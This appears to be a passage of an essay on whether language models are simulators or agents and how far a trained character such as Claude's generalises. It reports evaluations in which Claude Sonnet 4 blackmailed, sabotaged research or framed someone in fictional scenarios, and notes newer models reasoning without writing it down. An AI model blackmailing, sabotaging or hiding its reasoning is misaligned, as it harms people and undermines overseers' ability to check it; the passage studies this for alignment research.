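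Both views could be false, as they would be if a simple router chose the characters. Each could also be true of a different model. Or "goal" may be too vague for there to be any fact about whether a network has goals of its own, in which case neither view would be true, rather than both.

The disagreement affects which dangers developers should prepare for. Petillo and colleagues infer from the simulator description that AI systems based on language models are less likely to pursue alien goals than people who see them as agents assume. They also infer that misuse and failure to steer the characters may be bigger problems than previously thought. So although Petillo and colleagues treat "simulator" and "agent" as lenses, the two can lead to different predictions.

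They also warn against rescuing a theory by adding to it whenever it fails, as ancient astronomers added circles to their model of the planets. The suggestion that the Assistant's traits spread to other text could explain why Sonnet 4.5 would not continue the anthrax instructions, but it would be more convincing if we could use it to predict which traits would spread and where.

### Whether a character predicts new cases

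When people say that Claude is honest, they may only be summarizing how it has behaved so far. Danks's account of realism suggests a way to test this. If someone uses one concept of a dog for many tasks, how she sorts dogs from other animals should help us predict what she infers about them. Likewise, if a model's "character" is something the network uses in many settings, changing it in one setting should change what the model does in others.

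In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15 per cent. They then tried a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Misbehaviour fell to about 1 per cent, even though the assistant in these conversations only gave advice.

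Someone who thought of the training as improving a character's values could have predicted this result, but a list of the situations in the training examples would not have suggested it. OpenAI researchers similarly found that rewarding beneficial traits in one domain improved a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated ones.

Other results show that a character may not carry over so well. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

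Models can also learn different values from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different specifications of a model's values, then trained both on the same examples of how to behave. The two models adopted different values.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful about recent models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment is a better guide to the models of late 2026 than experiments on Sonnet 4, though it is a general judgement, not a measurement. A description of Claude's character can therefore predict its behaviour in new cases, but only experiments can show how far each trait extends. Lindsey's team also looks inside the models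 to learn what they were "thinking" when they misbehaved, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.
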